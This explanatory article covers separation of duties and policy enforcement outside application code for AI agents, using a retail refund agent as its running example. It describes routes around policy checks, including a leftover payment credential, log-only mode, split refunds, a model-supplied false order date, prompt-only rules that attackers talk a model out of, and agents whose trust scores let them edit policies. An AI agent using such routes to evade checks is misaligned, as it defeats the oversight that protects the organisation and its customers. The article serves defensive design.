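# Separation of duties between developers and security teams in AI deployments, and whether policy enforced outside application code resists bypass

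## What do separation of duties and external policy mean in an AI deployment?

Separation of duties means that no person or team can complete a sensitive change or action alone. Accountants used it to guard against fraud long before computers existed. In organisations that deploy AI systems, it mostly concerns the developers, who build the product, and a security team, which decides what the product may do.

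Separation of duties is often combined with external enforcement, which means checking each action against a policy in a component that neither the model nor the application code can alter. A policy is a machine-readable rule that defines what the system may do and under what conditions. Application code is the software developers write to make the AI product work, including its prompts (the written instructions to the model) and its connections to other systems.

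An organisation can have external enforcement without separation of duties, or the reverse. External enforcement protects against the AI system itself, or an outsider who has manipulated it, while separation of duties protects against error and misconduct by the organisation's own staff, including the product's developers.

Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions as well as provide text. It acts by making a tool call, a request to run a function, which in this case pays money back to a customer. The retailer's two rules are that the agent may refund only amounts under $500, and only within 90 days of the order. Customers write to the agent in ordinary language, and some will press for more than the rules allow.

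### Separation of duties

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, writes the *Federal Internal Control Standards* for managers of federal agencies. The standards separate authority, custody and accounting. One person approves a payment, another holds the money and a third keeps the books, because someone who did all three could steal and then hide the theft in the records. GAO applies the same reasoning to computer systems, where managers may need to assign design, testing and implementation to different people. It also acknowledges that separation cannot rule out fraud, because two employees can collude.

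*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) illustrates separation of duties with purchase orders. Someone who both creates and approves orders can approve a phony one and pocket the money. If different people handle the two steps, they would have to conspire to commit the fraud, which is easier to catch. The paper traces the idea's entry into computer security to the 1970s, when Saltzer and Schroeder made "separation of privilege" one of their eight design principles. They credited R. Needham with the reasoning that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open a lock that requires two keys.

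The standard US definition today is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. A chart of responsibilities is therefore not enough if everyone's account can still do everything. NIST largely leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, but in its discussion of the control it says that the security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. At the retailer, for example, the team that writes the refund policy should not be able to edit the log of refunds.

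NIST has not yet worked out what AC-5 requires for agents. Its project to adapt the catalogue to AI is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, after a September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The proposed use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems, but the outline NIST has released for discussion covers predictive AI.

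Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) explains the difference with a payment that one person initiates and another authorises. Under a static rule, nobody who holds the initiator role may also hold the authoriser role, so an administrator can check compliance from the list of role assignments alone. Under a dynamic rule, the same person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment they initiated. The dynamic rule is harder to enforce because the system must record who initiated each payment and check the identity, as well as the role, of anyone who tries to authorise it.

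That trouble can be worth taking because a static rule, Ferraiolo and Kuhn warn, can be so rigid that it costs a business more than the losses it prevents. Simon and Zurko call such a rule unrealistic, since people in real organisations often have good reasons to act in both roles. The meaning of "dynamic" varies, though. Simon and Zurko's "simple dynamic" form only bars a person from acting in both roles at the same time, and they discuss rules about a particular transaction as object-based and history-based separation. The distinction matters because someone barred only from acting in both roles at once could initiate a payment in the morning, switch roles, and authorise it after lunch.

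At the retailer, a static rule would bar anyone who can release new agent code from approving changes to the refund policy. A dynamic rule would let an engineer propose policy changes and approve colleagues' proposals, but not their own. Both rules depend on telling people apart. Simon and Zurko want the separation to hold between users, not just between accounts, because one person may have several accounts. The same problem arises when a developer's coding agent has its own account.

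### The parts of an AI deployment

A refund request passes through seven parts before the customer gets the money. The division of control below is typical, but companies differ, mostly over who controls the gateway. The gateway is a service between the agent and its tools that routes and checks tool calls.

| Part | In the refund example | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The customer who wants money back | Nobody in the company |
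| Prompt | The retailer's instructions plus the customer's message | Developers write the instructions |
| Model | Produces a proposed refund from the prompt | Developers choose it; an outside company usually trains it |
| Software that runs the agent | Turns the model's output into a tool call | Developers |
| Gateway | Receives the tool call and forwards or refuses it | Developers, or a platform or security team |
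| Tool | The function that issues the refund | Developers usually write the connection; a payments team may run the service behind it |
| Data | Order records and payment details | A database or payments team, though developers often hold credentials |

Developers normally control everything between the customer's message and the gateway, and often the gateway and the tool connection as well. If the $500 limit exists only in the parts they control, anyone who can release a new version of the agent can change the limit in the same release.

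### Policy engines, enforcement points and the reference monitor

When the agent makes a tool call, the policy engine compares the request with the policy and returns "allow" or "deny". The enforcement point then lets the request through or stops it. Suppose the agent proposes a $620 refund, which is over the limit. The gateway, which is the enforcement point here, holds the call and sends its details to the engine. The engine returns "deny", and the gateway refuses the call.

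A system can make the right decision without enforcing it. Many systems have a log-only mode, in which the engine records what it would have denied but blocks nothing. In that mode, the engine still reaches the right decision about the $620, but the customer gets the money anyway.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a commercial version of this design. Customers write policies in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or describe them in plain English for translation into Cedar. They store the policies in an engine and attach it to a gateway, which evaluates each tool call before the tool runs. Policies can set conditions on the user's identity and the call's inputs, such as the amount of a refund. AWS promises to intercept all agent traffic that passes through its gateways, but a call that reaches the payment service by another route is not checked.

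Half a century ago, computer scientists worked out what makes such a check trustworthy. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The main worry had shifted from outside intruders to malicious users, who had legitimate access and could run their own programs on the machine. A manipulated refund agent is in much the same position, since it already has valid access to the payment tool.

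Anderson's proposed answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of authorised types of access. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

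- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. At the retailer, a nightly job that pays refunds without passing through the gateway would need the same protection and scrutiny as the gateway.
- It must be protected from tampering. Anderson thought this one obvious, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no assurance.
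- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson showed how a real system could fail all of them. On the Honeywell 635 computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

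A modern policy engine for agents can be much smaller. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a policy gate, executor and audit log in 1,635 lines of Python, with 17 policy rules. The small size makes verification possible, but verification is still necessary, because running the system against test cases exposed four defects that design review had missed.

Anderson also worried that a designer or maintainer could plant a "trap door", a hidden way to suspend the controls, for a malicious user to open later. The remedy was to gather the security functions into a few modules and have fully vetted people write them in a secure environment. This approach relies on choosing trustworthy builders, whereas separation of duties limits what any one builder can do.

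NIST's catalogue still contains the three requirements, almost word for word, as control AC-25. The control is in none of the baselines (the starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems), according to CSF Tools' online listing, *AC-25*. An organisation can therefore adopt even the high baseline without committing to a reference monitor.

### Three meanings of "outside"

A policy that a vendor or standard describes as "outside" the application may be outside the prompt, outside the application's process, or outside the developers' permissions. These give quite different protection.

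A rule is outside the prompt when ordinary software applies it, whatever text the model produces. If the rule is only an instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund $500 or more", the model may follow it most of the time, but a persistent customer may talk the model out of it. Jing gave three language models a prompt that required explicit approval for dangerous actions. Together they let most of the dangerous operations through, and Jing concluded that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". Jing also reports that the verification standard for AI systems from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, requires application logic or a policy engine to enforce access decisions for agents and forbids leaving those decisions to the model. A single line in the refund agent's own code that compares the amount with 500 would meet this requirement.

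A process is a running program with its own memory. A rule is outside the application's process when the check runs in a separate program, often on a separate machine. An attacker who takes control of the agent's software also controls any check inside it. A check at a separate gateway can still enforce the rule, but only if the attacker has not also gained credentials for the gateway's settings or for the payment service behind it.

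A rule is outside the developers' permissions when they cannot edit the policy, detach the engine or route calls around the gateway without someone else's approval. This depends on accounts and approval rights, which an architecture diagram does not show. NIST treats disabling, circumventing or altering a security control as a privileged function that ordinary users must not be able to perform. The retailer's developers would have to count as ordinary users for the refund policy, even if their other work requires more access.

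A product can enforce policy outside the prompt and the agent's code and still let developers change that policy. The AWS service evaluates policies outside both, but AWS says it "enables developers to define and enforce security controls", and developers create the engines, write the policies and attach them to gateways. If the retailer keeps this arrangement, a developer who wants a $2,000 refund to go through can change the limit in the policy. The retailer can prevent this by reserving those permissions for another team in its account settings.

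Research prototypes tend to assume that the attacker cannot change the controls. Jing, for example, assumes that the attacker is the agent, or someone who has subverted it, and cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the log. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can get past a check, but it doesn't show whether a developer could rewrite one. Although the title refers to separation of duties, Jing's design divides duties between software components, not teams.

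### Three kinds of bypass

A bypass is any way an action can happen despite a policy meant to stop it. Suppose a customer wants an $800 refund on a recent order. The policy forbids the refund, but the money could still go out in three ways.

The action can avoid the check. For example, the agent's software may still contain a password for the payment service, left over from an early prototype, and use it to send the $800 refund there directly. The gateway never receives the call, so it has no record of it. This breaks Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. The remedy is to make the payment service reject refund requests that don't come from the gateway. A fault that makes the engine skip a rule also means the refund is never checked against that rule.

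Someone can change the check. For example, a developer with a backlog of complaints might raise the limit from $500 to $5,000 for the afternoon, or put the engine into log-only mode and forget to switch it back. The agent has done nothing unusual and the gateway works as built, but tamper protection has failed. The remedy is organisational. A policy change should need approval from the policy owner, the person or team entitled to give it, and developers should not be able to approve their own changes.

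The rules themselves can also allow the harm. If the agent issues two $400 refunds on the same order, the engine correctly allows both, because each is under $500 and within 90 days. Anderson's requirements don't prevent this, because they concern whether the mechanism applies the list of permissions faithfully, and here it does. The retailer needs a rule that limits the total refunded on each order. AWS supports conditions that keep a running total within a session, but a customer can come back the next day, so the total has to come from a record that persists across sessions.

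## Why keep developers from changing the policy?

Organisations have four main reasons for taking the policy out of developers' hands: developers have an incentive to loosen it, a second reader is needed to catch mistakes, rules scattered through code are hard to audit, and rules stored outside the code can change without a new software release. Only the first reason calls for approval by someone outside the development team. The second reader can be a colleague on the same team, and the last two are reasons to move the rules out of the application code, regardless of who edits them.

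### The reasons for separation

Developers are responsible for making the product work, so a rule that blocks an action makes their job harder. When the refund agent refuses a valid claim, the complaint goes to the team that built it. When the agent pays out too much, the loss usually comes out of another department's budget. Even an honest developer can therefore conclude that the limit is too low.

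Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) describe a simpler problem in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*. They argue that if the business never decides what an agent may do without human approval, the developer will "default to maximum autonomy because it is easier to build". They give no data for this. Clear instructions might fix that problem, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. The retailer's developers know that the limit is $500 and still have a reason to raise it.

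Security teams have the opposite incentive. They are blamed for incidents and get little credit for prompt refunds, so they may refuse too much or answer too slowly. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on AWS's interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still put AI work that takes days through reviews meant for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Interviews can't show how common this is, but it is a serious drawback of separation. A team that runs an agent in secret won't route it through the company's gateway, so slow approval can lead people to avoid the check.

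A second reader can catch mistakes that the author misses. Someone who means to type 500 but types 5000 may well see 500 when they check their own work. An optional control in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to the components the organisation selects. Both need the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved.

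That condition can favour a colleague over an outsider. A security analyst who doesn't know the refund business might pass a rule that counts the 90 days from delivery instead of from the order, a mistake that another developer on the team would be more likely to notice. Two-person approval also takes time, and NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

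Auditing is harder when rules are scattered. Suppose the $500 limit appears in the refund agent, the website's returns page and a script that the call centre uses. An auditor has to find all three and check that they agree. With a central policy, the auditor reads one rule and one history of changes. Axiomatics, which sells authorisation software, advertises a single audit trail across every application and agent, though the trail can cover only requests that reach the policy engine. A central policy is just as easy to read if developers can edit it, but separation makes its history more trustworthy, because the people with a reason to loosen a rule can't do so without someone else's recorded approval.

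Speed is the reason vendors stress most. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents the product as a way for security, compliance and operations teams to set rules "without modifying agent code". If fraudsters started exploiting the refund agent on a Friday night, the security team could cut the limit to $100 without waiting for developers to release a new version.

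A mistaken rule would take effect just as quickly. The pre-release text of OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* has two safeguards against this, both at its strictest level. Automated checks in the release process test changes to spending limits and similar budgets, and software that fetches its policy from elsewhere confirms that it has received the approved version. Aurelius and Vitruvius send an agent's rules through the same release process as other software, which gives up some speed in exchange for testing. Because they also put developers in charge of that process, this does little to stop developers from changing the rules.

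### What standards and law require

Most of the relevant standards limit who may change a system or require a record of approval, but few require the approver to come from another team.

NIST's separation-of-duties control, AC-5, applies to moderate- and high-impact systems but not low-impact ones, according to STIGViewer's *Separation of Duties*. Agencies choose which duties to divide, so an agency could separate its developers from its audit staff, leave the developers in charge of the AI policy, and still have a documented separation of duties.

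The companion control on changes, CM-5, applies at all three levels. According to STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, an organisation must define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who can change a system, and only "qualified and authorized individuals" may initiate changes. Those individuals could be the developers. The two-person rule described above is an optional addition to CM-5.

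Payment-card rules come closer to requiring separate people. Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires businesses to separate roles between production systems, which serve real customers, and the systems on which developers build and test. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, which reproduces the standard's wording, gives the purpose as ensuring that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". A note allows one person to hold several roles in organisations with few staff, if additional procedures provide accountability. SECURITM reproduces more of the note, including its example of a developer who is also an administrator.

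Financial-reporting law bears on this question indirectly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US-listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. It also directed the PCAOB, the board that oversees US auditors, to set standards for how auditors report on that assessment. Refunds reduce a retailer's revenue, so controls over a refund agent could matter to an auditor if the sums were large enough. The PCAOB's current *Auditing Standards* include one on identifying and assessing the risks of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead investors.

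The Act doesn't specify who should approve a software change, but auditors' expectations add pressure. Toppan Merrill's *PCAOB spotlights and trends for internal controls* lists separation of duties among the areas where deficiencies have recurred since 2013, along with general IT controls, such as those over system access and changes. Toppan Merrill sells services to companies that face these audits, so it has an interest in stressing the audits' demands.

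OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* separates the model from the access decision, rather than developers from security teams. The pre-release text makes the rule against leaving that decision to the model a Level 2 requirement, and the standard recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Developers can follow the rule and still write both the application logic and the policy. OWASP also states that the standard, now at version 1.0, is not a governance framework. Its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, summarised in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, warns against relying on hidden instructions alone to enforce policy. That warning also concerns where the policy is placed rather than who may edit it.

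Companies use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organisation, to assign responsibilities and review how well they meet them. Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone don't prove that AI controls work. A certified company could still need to test whether its developers can edit the refund policy.

| Requirement | Who must follow it | Does it require separate people? |
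|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-5 | US federal agencies, for moderate- and high-impact systems | Yes, but the agency chooses which duties to separate |
| NIST CM-5 | US federal agencies, for all systems | No, it restricts who may make changes |
| Two-person addition to CM-5 | Organisations that select it | Yes, two people for each covered change |
| PCI DSS 6.5.4 | Businesses that handle card data, usually by contract | Separate roles, though small teams may use other procedures |
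| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | US-listed companies | Not in the Act, but auditors look for it |
| OWASP AISVS | Nobody, unless a contract or company policy adopts it | No, it keeps access decisions away from the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract or company policy adopts it | The organisation allocates responsibilities itself |

### Evidence on approval by outsiders

The legal case for internal controls is based more on experience than on measurement. The PCAOB traced its first major auditing standard to "spectacular audit failures and corporate malfeasance", and argued that effective controls are the foundation of reliable financial reporting. The scandals explain why Congress acted, but they don't show how much fraud a second approver prevents or whether the approver has to come from another team.

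The best-known figures on outside approval are evidence against it. They come from DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of people who build and run software. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud, sorted respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers on four measures: how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail.

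Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a formal process required an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes before release), to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow teams down, so that they release larger batches less often and more of their changes fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

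The result agrees with earlier work by the same research group. In *Accelerate*, the book that preceded the survey, Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that outside approval went with slower delivery and slower recovery, and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all". One sentence in the 2019 report describes the earlier research as finding a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which, read literally, would mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. However, the report's next paragraph and the book both indicate that there was no such benefit.

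The survey can't show that outside approval caused the poor performance, because it questioned people at a single point in time and looked for correlations in their answers. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and respondents' own contacts, and acknowledges that the sample was probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach that favours small, frequent releases. The link between approvals and performance was also statistically weaker than most others in the analysis. It was significant at the 5% level, while most were significant at the 0.1% level.

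Some companies may also have set up committees because they were already performing badly. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding more approvals. In addition, two of the four parts of the performance measure reward speed, so any process that makes people wait will tend to lower a team's score, even if the wait is worthwhile.

The finding on failed changes avoids that last problem and is more troubling for supporters of outside approval. But in this kind of research, a failed change is one that disrupts the service and needs repair. If a developer raises the refund limit to $5,000 and the new policy loads without trouble, the change counts as a success. The survey therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how well committees prevent outages, but very little about whether a separate approver would stop someone from loosening a security rule.

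Later sources haven't filled that gap. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, associated effective change management with more automation and much less manual approval. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* applies the 2.6 figure from 2019 to banks but adds no new measurement. DORA's own guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey.

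### Separation without a committee

DORA objects to slow approval from outside the team, but in its 2019 report it accepts the principle behind separation of duties, that no individual should control a process from end to end. DORA proposes peer review instead, in which another member of the team approves each change before it joins the main version of the code. The system records who wrote the change and who approved it, which gives auditors the evidence they need.

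Automated checks can back up the reviewer. DORA gives the example of a check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs beyond a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Similarly, the retailer could let developers set the refund limit anywhere up to $600 with a colleague's approval and have an automated check reject anything higher.

This works well against mistakes but less well against the incentive problem, because the colleague has the same deadline and hears the same complaints. If developers can also change the automated check, two of them could raise its ceiling to $5,000 and then raise the limit to match. If another team controls the ceiling, developers can make routine changes quickly and need outside approval only for unusual ones.

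DORA's guidance is compatible with that arrangement. It advises organisations to build security controls into the platform and infrastructure instead of reviewing each release by hand, and to scrutinise high-risk changes more than routine ones. It also leaves change boards a role in business decisions that need senior approval, such as whether to accept more risk to release sooner. Markovic describes a similar approach to AI projects at Bradesco, a Brazilian bank. Bradesco assigns each project a risk level and matching controls based on a series of questions, such as whether it uses personal data and whether a human must stay involved.

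An external policy can reduce the need for outside approval. If the gateway refuses any refund of $500 or more, whatever the agent's code does, the security team has less reason to inspect each new version of the agent. The exception is a release that needs new permissions. A developer who adds a tool for sending gift cards may have to wait for the policy owner to allow it, which could be as frustrating as waiting for a committee's approval.

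### Who should own the policy?

People who agree that developers shouldn't have the final say still disagree about who should. The main candidates are the security team, the platform team and the agent's business owner.

In its launch announcement, AWS assigns rule-setting to security, compliance and operations teams. These teams are used to thinking about misuse, and their success doesn't depend on how many refunds the agent completes. AWS's product documentation assigns the same job to developers, so the customer has to decide who sets the rules.

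Platform Engineering, an industry website, argues that platform engineers, rather than developers or security teams, should build and own the controls on agents. Platform engineers run the shared systems on which other teams build, and they already manage the release process and the places where agents run. The website says security teams are used to predictable software and struggle with AI systems that aren't, which leads to blanket bans in 16.9% of organisations. It also contrasts the 69.7% of organisations that have AI policies with the 89% of platform engineers who use AI daily. That comparison proves little, since one figure counts organisations and the other counts people, and the engineers may well be following their employers' policies.

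Platform Engineering's better argument is that the same people should design the limits and the feedback an agent gets after a denial. An agent that receives only an error may keep retrying the same call, whereas one that also receives the reason can try something else. If the error shows that $620 is over the limit, the refund agent can pass the customer to a member of staff. That is a good reason for platform engineers to run the gateway, but it doesn't qualify them to decide how much a customer should get back. They also serve the developers, so they may feel some of the same pressure to say yes. The article promotes a white paper produced with Coder, which has a commercial interest in how companies run coding agents.

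Aurelius and Vitruvius give the main decisions to the business owner, the manager responsible for the work the agent does. That person should decide which actions the agent may take alone, which it must report, which need human approval, and how much money it may put at risk. Engineers can't settle these questions from technical knowledge. Whether to refund a loyal customer after 95 days, for example, depends on how much the retailer will pay to keep that customer.

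The business owner isn't neutral, however. A head of customer service whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores has as much reason as any developer to want a generous limit. Aurelius and Vitruvius also leave developers to implement the rules in code. Unless someone restricts the developers' permissions, they can disregard the business owner's decision.

These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because "owning" a policy can mean deciding what it says, running the system that enforces it, or approving changes to it. At the retailer, the head of customer service could set the refund limit, platform engineers could run the gateway, and the security team could approve any increase. The hard case is when the head of customer service wants a $2,000 limit for regular customers and the security team refuses. Aurelius and Vitruvius would let the business owner decide, since the money and the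 customers are the business's concern. A company that also wants protection from the business owner's incentives would need to give the decision to someone senior to both.

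## Where can the policy check sit, and what does each place guarantee?

Some component has to check each refund against the refund policy, no matter who owns the policy. The retailer could put the check in the prompt, in a library inside the agent's program, in a gateway in front of the tools, in a filter that the model provider runs on every model call, in the operating system's sandbox, or in the payment tool itself. A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and programs that a process can reach.

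Where the policy check sits affects which rules it can apply and determines who could turn it off. It can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on, so a component without access to the order date can't apply the 90-day limit.

### The prompt

A rule in the prompt, such as offering a refund only to customers who describe a fault, can depend on meaning because the model reads its instructions alongside the whole conversation.

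A rule in the prompt is weak because the model receives it in the same stream of text as everything else. Microsoft points out that this stream includes the user's messages, retrieved documents and tool results, any of which an attacker may have written. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says that language models don't reliably tell commands from data, and advises treating the model as an untrusted actor. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, on the protocol that many agents use to reach their tools, reports that more than one in four adversarial attempts succeeded against rules enforced only through the prompt.

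*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 14 let users specify policies. These systems usually take the policy as a plain-language file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that the coding agent Claude Code reads. The model has to interpret and follow the file, even when an attacker is manipulating the model. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave.

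Developers can change the prompt in any release. Stating the refund limit there is still useful, because the agent will then propose fewer refunds that another check has to refuse.

### A library inside the application's process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open source in April 2026, is a library that checks tool calls inside the agent's own program. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that the toolkit attaches to the extension points of agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. When the agent proposes a tool call, the framework passes it to the toolkit's policy engine before running the tool. The engine compares the call and its parameters with rules that a company can write in Cedar, Rego (the language of a widely used open-source policy engine) or YAML, a plain configuration format.

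*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Linux and open-source blog, describes an engine with two layers. One matches actions against configurable patterns, and the other is a classifier that estimates what an action is for, such as destroying or extracting data. The classifier can block the action, send it to a person or lower the agent's trust score, but it can misjudge an action in a way that an exact comparison of two numbers can't. The rules and thresholds are in files separate from the agent's code, so a security team could own those files while developers own the rest.

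The main attraction is speed. The engine evaluates a rule in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and in a single program that is the whole delay. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* puts the delay at 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction when many agents exchange messages, mostly because of network travel and cryptographic checks.

Microsoft's launch post compares the engine to an operating system's kernel, the core program that every other program must go through to reach files or the network. But the limitations page describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, with no operating-system or hardware isolation. Unlike a program that needs the kernel to open a file, the refund agent's code could call the payment service without reaching the toolkit's hook.

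Even when everything works, the toolkit doesn't detect when a series of permitted actions is harmful in combination. In Microsoft's example, a policy allows an agent to read a database and to post on Slack, so the agent can read the customer list and post it in a public channel. The log records whether the engine allowed an action, but not whether the action succeeded. The toolkit also doesn't track the passwords and access tokens that an agent has accumulated from earlier tasks.

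Developers can switch the check off by removing the library or not loading its policy files. Agents may also gain some control over the check. In the default setup mosiddi describes, agents earn trust scores from 0 to 1,000, and those at 900 or above get full system access, including the ability to modify policies. Companies can change these settings, and those that want external enforcement should do so.

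The toolkit can also run as a "sidecar", a separate container beside the agent's own. This protects the engine's memory from the agent's program. Enforcement still depends on the program submitting its calls and following the engine's decisions, unless something else prevents it from reaching the tools directly.

#### A common interface

Each agent framework has its own extension points, so a company that uses three frameworks may have to write the same rule three times. In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an attempt at a common interface. A portable file, the manifest, lists which policies apply at each of eight points: when the agent starts, when a user's message arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when the agent gives its final answer, and when it shuts down.

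At each point, the host program (the software that runs the agent) supplies a snapshot of the context. The policy engine returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate", and the host carries out the verdict. In Microsoft's demonstration, an email agent must not write to outsiders, and the same manifest and rule produce the same denial in Python and JavaScript programs.

A security team could therefore write and audit a rule once for agents built on different frameworks. But the specification doesn't make the host more trustworthy. A faulty host could omit earlier refunds from the snapshot, and the engine would then apply the rule correctly, but to incomplete facts. A compromised host could ignore the denial.

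### A gateway in front of the tools

Amazon's AgentCore Policy checks tool calls at a gateway, and AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out what happens to a refund request:

1. The agent's software sends the gateway a tool call, containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. It also sends a login token that identifies the user.
2. The gateway builds an authorisation request from them. The user becomes the "principal", the tool becomes the "action", the gateway is the "resource", and the tool's arguments go into the "context". Other facts in the token, such as the user's role, become tags on the principal.
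3. The policy engine compares the request with every policy that applies to it, and the gateway acts on the answer.

The rules are written in Cedar, and each one permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches, and allows it if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, it denies the request, so an engine with no rules denies everything. The order of the rules makes no difference.

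#### Four refunds

AWS illustrates Cedar with two rules that correspond to the retailer's. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date.

| Refund | Permit rule: under $500 | Forbid rule: order more than 90 days old | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 at 20 days | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
| $500 at 20 days | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Deny |
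| $700 at 20 days | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Deny |
| $300 at 120 days | Matches | Matches | Deny |

The engine denies the $500 and $700 refunds only because no rule permits them. If someone added a rule permitting refunds of up to $1,000 for Platinum customers, the engine would allow a Platinum customer's $700 refund. It would still deny the refund at 120 days, whatever permit rules were added, because the forbid rule would still match. A limit that must hold whatever rules other people add should be a forbid rule that those people can't edit or delete.

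The $500 refund shows how easily a written requirement and its code can differ. *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a similar rule as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts below 500. The engine follows the code, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500.

#### What Cedar's restrictions make possible

Cedar has no loops or stored state, which makes it much less expressive than an ordinary programming language. These limits let AWS translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and prove facts about them. The analysis can find a rule that never matches, such as one that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum. It can also find a rule that permits everything, or a forbid rule that makes a permit rule pointless.

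The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition units now qualifies for a discount that it didn't qualify for before. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, which a reviewer could easily miss because the added condition looks stricter.

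This kind of proof covers the rules as written. It wouldn't flag the mismatch over "$500 or less", because both versions of the limit are logically sound. Someone who knows what the retailer intended would have to test a refund of exactly $500.

The gateway also applies the rules before the agent proposes anything. When the agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny, so the model never receives their names.

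#### Login tokens and the model's arguments

A gateway rule can use facts from the login token and from the tool call's arguments, but the two sources deserve different amounts of trust.

When a customer logs in, an identity provider (the service that verifies who people are) issues a token that lists facts about the customer, such as "Silver" status, and signs it with a secret key. If anyone changed "Silver" to "Platinum", the signature would no longer match and the gateway would reject the token. The model doesn't hold the key, so no conversation with it can produce a valid token with a better status.

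The model writes the arguments based on whatever it has read, so they may be wrong if it misinterpreted the customer or relied on a lie. AWS separates these arguments from token data in a rule that grants discounts to Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The rule takes the tier from the token and the quantity from the model.

A false argument does little harm when it also determines the result. If the model gives the refund amount as $300, the gateway checks $300 and the customer receives $300. A false order date is more dangerous because it misstates a past event. In AWS's 90-day rule, the model supplies the date as a tool input. If it reports a 120-day-old order as 20 days old, the forbid rule doesn't match and the engine allows the refund.

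To fix this, trusted code at the gateway or in the payment service should look up the date from the order number. Since the model also supplies the order number, that code should confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values as the types a tool input can have, but no type for dates. The retailer may therefore need to express the order's age as a whole number of days, which trusted code should also calculate.

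A signature proves who issued a fact, but the fact may still be wrong or out of date. A customer who lost Platinum status this morning may keep the benefits until the token expires. The token may also describe someone other than the customer. In *Policy Overview*, the logged-in user is called "refund-agent", and a token for the agent's own account contains nothing about the customer.

#### Rules about earlier calls

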